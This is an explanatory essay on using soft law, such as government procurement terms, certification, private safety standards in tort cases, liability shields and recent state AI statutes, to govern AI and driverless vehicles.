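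They also hope that good practice will spread, since a vendor may find it cheaper to treat all its customers alike. Government contracts had this effect on data encryption and energy-efficient buildings. With AI, the effect probably depends on the requirement. A vendor that has to retrain a model to make it less biased has little reason to keep selling the old one, but if the contract only gives officials a right to inspect the system, the vendor can easily deny that right to everyone else.

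Few provisions in actual state AI contracts deal with transparency, fairness or accountability. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of these contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77 percent of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3 percent as dealing with transparency and 2.4 percent as dealing with fairness and accountability. These shares don't show how many contracts lack protection, because one strong clause can matter more than many pages of boilerplate. But some of the contracts last more than ten years, so an agency that left out a condition may have to wait that long to add it.

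Many AI acquisitions also bypass the process in which a buyer would set conditions. City employees buy cheap AI tools with government purchasing cards, accept donated systems or use free ones such as ChatGPT, and vendors add AI features to software the city already has. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* concludes that most guidance on responsible procurement doesn't apply to the majority of AI acquisitions.

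Even a buyer that sets conditions may not be able to judge vendors' answers. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, cites a warning from British digital regulators that vendors can choose the performance measure that makes them look best, and that some buyers don't know which measures matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a partial remedy, a fact sheet on which the vendor has to state the system's training data, performance and known biases. This makes vendors easier to compare, but somebody still has to verify what they write. Sanchez-Graells goes further and concludes that procurement is the wrong way to regulate digital technology, recommending mandatory requirements and external oversight instead.

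Federal policy in the United States shows that a buyer's conditions can be strong but easy to change. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to stop using AI that affects safety or rights unless they followed minimum practices, as ITIF's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024) recounts. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025. In July 2025 an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government directed agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

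Governments can use the same purchasing power for quite different aims. Gutierrez's statements include a French policy of using procurement to support European industries and a Korean one of helping businesses to gain "early dominance". Ben Dor and Coglianese consider it an advantage that agencies can adapt contract terms as norms evolve. But a vendor that makes an expensive change for one administration may find that it is worth nothing under the next.

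### Journals, funders and professional societies

Marchant's favourite success story comes from stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in a top journal have to show that they followed agreed research standards. He told the Carnegie Council that this had been "a powerful incentive". He gives no figures on compliance, but the explanation is plausible. A scientist's career depends on publication, the journal can ask for proof of ethical approval before publication, and it has plenty of other papers to choose from.

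Grant funders have similar influence, and Marchant suggested that universities could add AI guidelines to annual staff evaluations or to the work of their existing research oversight committees. These measures influence academics much more than companies, because a company can release a model without publishing a paper and the largest developers don't depend on research grants.

Professional societies can both write and enforce standards, and Marchant discussed these two roles in a paper in the *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By 2019 the IEEE had approved work on fourteen standards on the ethics and governance of AI, but its power to enforce them is limited because an engineer who leaves the IEEE can go on building AI. A lawyer, by contrast, needs a licence and can lose it for misconduct. A society's rules are therefore most effective in professions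 that already require a licence, such as law and medicine, when their members use AI in their work.

### Certification and the limits of market pressure

Business partners may influence AI companies more than any of these bodies do, because every company needs customers. A buyer that can't inspect a supplier's work can ask for a certificate, as many companies already do with ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management.

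In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) explain why AI buyers need this help. Some qualities of a product, such as whether a hiring system is biased, emerge only after many observations. Others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before selling it, can't be seen from outside. They call the second kind "Potemkin attributes", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

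In a hypothetical market, buyers would pay $100,000 for a well-tested hiring system and $60,000 for an untested one, and testing adds $30,000 to the cost of each sale. If buyers could tell the two apart, a vendor that tested could charge $40,000 more and come out $10,000 ahead. If they can't, both kinds of system sell for the same price, and a vendor that tests earns $30,000 less per sale than one that doesn't. Vendors therefore stop testing, even though buyers would have paid for it.

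A certificate can restore the difference in price if it is accurate. Suppose that every tested system gets one, but so do some untested systems. If exactly a quarter of untested systems got certificates, an untested system would sell for $70,000 on average, the same as a tested one brings in after the cost of testing. If more than a quarter did, skipping the tests would be more profitable on average.

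Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. They also warn that a company can meet every criterion of a badly designed program without doing any good. They cite ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, as evidence that certification can work. Studies found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that companies with such practices performed better. These are correlations, though, and well-run companies may be more willing to seek a certificate.

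In 2021 the same authors found that AI certification programs had neglected process management. ISO 42001, an international standard for AI governance systems, has since helped fill that gap, and KPMG obtained certification under it in November 2025, according to CFO Dive. Such certification gives buyers useful information about a company's procedures but does not show that a particular product is safe.

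Even a perfectly accurate certificate won't create demand for safety. An employer buying hiring software mainly wants good staff at a low cost, and the applicants a biased system rejects aren't the vendor's customers. The employer could know exactly how biased the system is and still buy it. Cihon and colleagues accept that voluntary certification depends on customers who value what it certifies, and they suggest that governments can strengthen it through tax credits or liability for harm.

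## Courts, consumer protection and liability shields

Market pressure does little to protect people who aren't customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm, lets that pedestrian sue a manufacturer they never dealt with. The prospect of such lawsuits gives companies an incentive to take care beforehand, and insurance weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

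In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The level of care the court expects is called the standard of care. A design-defect claim concerns the product instead. Depending on the state, the court asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the harm, or whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect. A plaintiff who wins gets compensation for the loss. If the company acted recklessly or wantonly, the court may add punitive damages.

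### How a voluntary standard enters a case

A jury deciding whether engineers took reasonable care needs something to compare their work with, so either side can offer a private standard as evidence. An expert witness usually explains what the standard requires and whether the company met it.

Marchant wrote in 2019 that a company's failure to follow a well-known standard could be evidence of negligence. In *AI Soft Law and the Mitigation of Product Liability Risk* (2021), Joshua Kalanic and colleagues at ASU concluded from US case law that following a standard is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care, and that it often defeats a claim for punitive damages.

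*Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) develops the argument with several decades of cases. Compliance partly protects a company from liability, while non-compliance helps the plaintiff's case without necessarily deciding it. In one case, a designer's stairs didn't meet a voluntary standard, and the court held that this alone was enough evidence of a defect to put before a jury. In Georgia, punitive damages are generally improper where a company has followed the relevant regulations and industry standards. Courts have made exceptions for companies that resisted a safer design to save money, or that knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone.

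Courts don't treat compliance as conclusive because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though most tug operators didn't supply radios either.

### Standards for driverless cars

Marchant applies the argument to autonomous vehicles. The US road safety regulator has thought it too early to write specific standards for them. Federal vehicle standards have to rest on objective, repeatable tests. A manufacturer can easily design a car to pass those tests, but the danger lies in situations that nobody thought to test.

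Private bodies have filled some of the gap with their own standards. In a review of Marchant's article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Ronen Avraham describes ISO 26262 as aimed at random hardware and software failures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020 and revised in 2022, requires a written safety case in which the manufacturer identifies the hazards, argues that the vehicle deals with them, and supports the argument with test results and other evidence. The manufacturer can choose its own engineering methods.

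Experts from vehicle manufacturers helped write these standards, yet Marchant found that no manufacturer of autonomous vehicles had publicly committed to any of them. Unlike a compatibility standard, a safety standard costs money and brings legal responsibility, so Marchant wants courts to provide the missing incentive by giving weight to compliance.

### One crash and two manufacturers

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a man crossing the road at dusk with a mattress on a handcart. The sensors and brakes work, but the software misclassifies the mattress as a parked trailer and predicts that it won't move. The man's losses come to $4m. Consider two versions of this case, one in which the manufacturer followed the UL 4600 standard and one in which it ignored it.

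In both versions, the jury in most states can hear about UL 4600. Compliance with ISO 26262 would help neither manufacturer much, because nothing broke, and a court may exclude a standard that doesn't address the risk at issue. Pennsylvania is an exception. Its Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer can't defend a strict-liability design claim by showing that it followed industry standards, because such evidence concerns the manufacturer's conduct and the claim concerns the product.

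On negligence, the first manufacturer can show the jury its safety case, including any analysis of pedestrians with bulky loads. This could hurt the company if the documents also show that it knew about the weakness and did nothing. The second manufacturer has no safety case, and the plaintiff's expert will say that it failed to use a published method for finding such hazards. The company can reply that the standard is voluntary and that its competitors haven't publicly committed to it either. The plaintiff also has to prove that a proper analysis would have prevented the crash.

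UL 4600 matters less to the design-defect claim because it doesn't prescribe a design. Whether a developer followed it doesn't prove whether the software was as good as it could reasonably have been, so both sides need experts on the software itself.

The difference is greatest for punitive damages. A manufacturer that documented its hazards and tested for them looks much less reckless than one that did neither. The figures below are invented and include a punitive award of $20m.

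| | Followed UL 4600 | Ignored UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the case | 40% | 60% |
| Expected compensation | $1.6m | $2.4m |
| Chance of punitive damages after losing | 2% | 20% |
| Expected punitive damages | $0.16m | $2.4m |
| Total expected cost | $1.76m | $4.8m |

Following the standard saves the company about $3m for each such crash, and nearly three-quarters of the saving comes from punitive damages. If compliance cost $5m a year and the company expected only one such crash a year, the saving alone would not cover the cost.

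### What 107 decisions show

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, looked at how courts have used standards. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and read the results for decisions that discussed standards in substance. They compared the resulting 107 cases by, among other things, what each standard was supposed to prove, who wrote it, and whether it applied to the defendant.

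They found that compliance is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. Many of the disputes were about evidence. Courts asked whether an expert had chosen a relevant standard and applied it properly, and some excluded experts who mentioned a standard without using it.

A standard's date also affects how courts use it as evidence. Mississippi's Supreme Court refused to treat a 1975 IEEE standard as proof of what engineers widely knew in 1974. A federal appeals court, however, let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. AI cases will raise this problem often, because the standards are new and companies keep changing their models after release.

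The survey can't show how often compliance wins a case. Hurwitz and Lu describe the sample as too limited for statistical analysis, and it contains only reported decisions, so it misses suits that settled without one. They also had ChatGPT search their case summaries for patterns and draft the survey and the discussion of AI, which Hurwitz then revised. They disclose this and describe their checks for invented citations, but one footnote still merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into a single Michigan decision. A lawyer should look up the cases before relying on them. The main finding is safer to rely on because it matches Marchant's reading of the law.

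Fryc goes further in *Incentives or Obligations*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and writes that courts are "already using frameworks like NIST's AI RMF" (the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) to define the standard of care. But the two decisions Fryc cites for this date from 2000 and 2012, before the framework appeared in 2023. One involved a school district and the other a cruise line.

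Fryc cites one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot, but only as an example of plaintiffs treating AI as a defective product. The court let the main claims proceed in May 2025, and a settlement was reported in January 2026, before any ruling on what care the company owed. Hurwitz and Lu's two AI examples are *Garcia* and Tesla's marketing of "Full Self-Driving". Neither case tested a developer against NIST's framework. Fryc's claim is a reasonable forecast, but these cases don't support it as a description of what courts do now.

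### Objections to relying on private standards

Most people who know enough to write a safety standard work for the companies that would have to follow it, and they could write a weak one. Marchant replies that these experts usually want to improve safety, that standards committees also include academics, officials and campaigners, and that a plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury a standard is too lenient. The last reply is the strongest, but it only works if following the standard gives a company partial rather than complete protection from liability.

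Including people from outside the industry on a standards committee can weaken the standard as evidence in court. Marchant cites a Wisconsin decision that a ladder standard was not evidence of industry custom because some of the people who wrote it came from outside the industry. He calls the decision wrong-headed because it penalises a committee for seeking balance.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) object in *Regulatory Markets* that relying on industry for standards leaves choices about values to private actors whom voters can't hold to account. One such choice is how much risk a driverless car may impose on pedestrians, which engineering expertise can't settle.

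Avraham observes that Marchant leaves the standard-setting process as it is, whereas Avraham's own earlier proposal for medicine would rebuild it. Private bodies would write clinical guidelines, and doctors who followed them would have complete immunity from malpractice claims. The guideline writers would instead be liable if their guidelines were inefficiently dangerous. Marchant's proposal is easier to adopt because it needs no new institutions, and it leaves juries free to find against a company that followed a poor standard.

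Standards may also overlap or conflict. Marchant says the five main standards for autonomous vehicles fit together like a jigsaw, but he asks what should happen when a manufacturer follows only some of them. One possibility he mentions is a shield in proportion to the number followed. That would work badly in the mattress case, where a manufacturer could get most of the shield by following standards that have nothing to do with the crash. It would make more sense to ask whether the company followed the standard that covers the hazard. Even then, the jury would have to decide whether it did, and no third party yet certifies compliance with any of these standards.

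Finally, most standards are copyrighted and cost a couple of hundred dollars each. Marchant suggests that whoever relies on one in court could buy copies for the judge and jury. That would give the court access to the standard, but pedestrians would still have to pay to read the rules meant to protect them.

### Shields written into statute

A legislature can give compliance with standards much more legal force than a court would. Texas law presumes that a vehicle maker isn't liable if it met the relevant federal safety standards, though a plaintiff can argue that a standard was inadequate. Michigan went further for prescription drugs. Under the statute its Supreme Court applied in 2003, federal approval protected a manufacturer almost completely. Both laws rely on government standards, whereas the ASU proposal for AI would give private standards a similar role.

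*Private Standards as Liability Shields*, by Marchant, Jordan Buckwald and others, proposes that states shield AI systems from liability if they conform to recognised, comprehensive risk-management standards. The paper warns that states could otherwise impose conflicting requirements and hold back innovation. A shared standard would let a company do the same work for every state. The paper discusses drawbacks but concludes that shields are a "simple, positive step".

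A shield's effect depends on how complete it is. In the mattress case, a complete shield would cut the compliant manufacturer's expected cost from $1.76m to zero. That would strengthen the incentive to comply, but lawsuits would give the manufacturer no reason to do more than the standard requires, and the injured man would bear the whole $4m loss. A shield against punitive damages alone would leave him his claim for compensation. Courts already protect compliant companies fairly well, so this narrower shield would save the manufacturer only another $0.16m, and its main benefit would be certainty.

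Risk-management standards, like ISO 42001, mostly cover a company's procedures rather than the safety of a particular product. This makes it harder to justify a complete liability shield for companies that follow them.

Other proposals would protect developers from different kinds of claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would shield privately certified developers from liability when customers misuse their models. According to The Dispatch, a Californian bill, SB 813, offered to protect developers from all tort claims if they met the standards of a state-licensed private body. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would give developers a safe harbour from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems and send the attorney general a data sheet that includes the results of red-teaming (deliberate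 attempts to make a system fail). Companies that only use the systems would have lighter duties.

### How soft law hardens, and how it can soften again

Marchant wrote in 2019 that soft law sometimes "hardens" into regulation. His AI example was a 2018 California resolution that expressed support for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles from a 2017 conference, but imposed no requirements.

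Recent laws give companies further incentives to follow AI standards and frameworks. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether and how far they use national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer can comply by disclosing that it uses very few, so the law relies on reputational pressure to encourage wider use. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, following NIST's framework or another recognised one can support a defence in a state enforcement action, though the defence doesn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it presumes that a company complies with the Act's requirements to the extent that it follows official European standards covering them.

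Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk-management program in line with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. To reward compliance, it also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review and otherwise followed such a framework, as IRMI sets out.

None of this took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, about six weeks before the Act was due to start, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs, the annual impact assessments and the defences, which companies had little need for without the duties.

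Colorado's new law deals mainly with transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions about them, such as hiring or lending. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Companies that adopted ISO 42001 only to prepare for the 2024 Act no longer have that reason to keep it.

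### When a company breaks its promise

A company can also give soft law some legal force by publicly claiming to follow it. Marchant included the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, on his 2019 list for this reason. He argued that its power over deceptive practices covers a company that publicly commits to a code of conduct and then breaks it.

A case from January 2025 comes close to enforcing AI soft law. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a private standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The company agreed to pay $1 million. But the case concerned what a product could do for its customers. A promise to develop AI responsibly is much vaguer, so the FTC would find it harder to prove that a company had broken it.

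Private plaintiffs can also use a company's broken promises in court. In one case that Hurwitz and Lu collected, the court let experts testify that a company had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it. In another, where the plaintiffs had suffered only financial losses, the court refused to hold a company to an industry policy it had adopted.

A public commitment is therefore riskier than a private decision to comply. A manufacturer that follows UL 4600 without announcing it can still show its safety case to a jury after a crash, and it gives the FTC no promise to enforce. This may partly explain why the manufacturers that helped write the standards haven't publicly committed to them. So a partial shield in court could lead more companies to follow the standards without giving buyers or the public any way to know which ones do.
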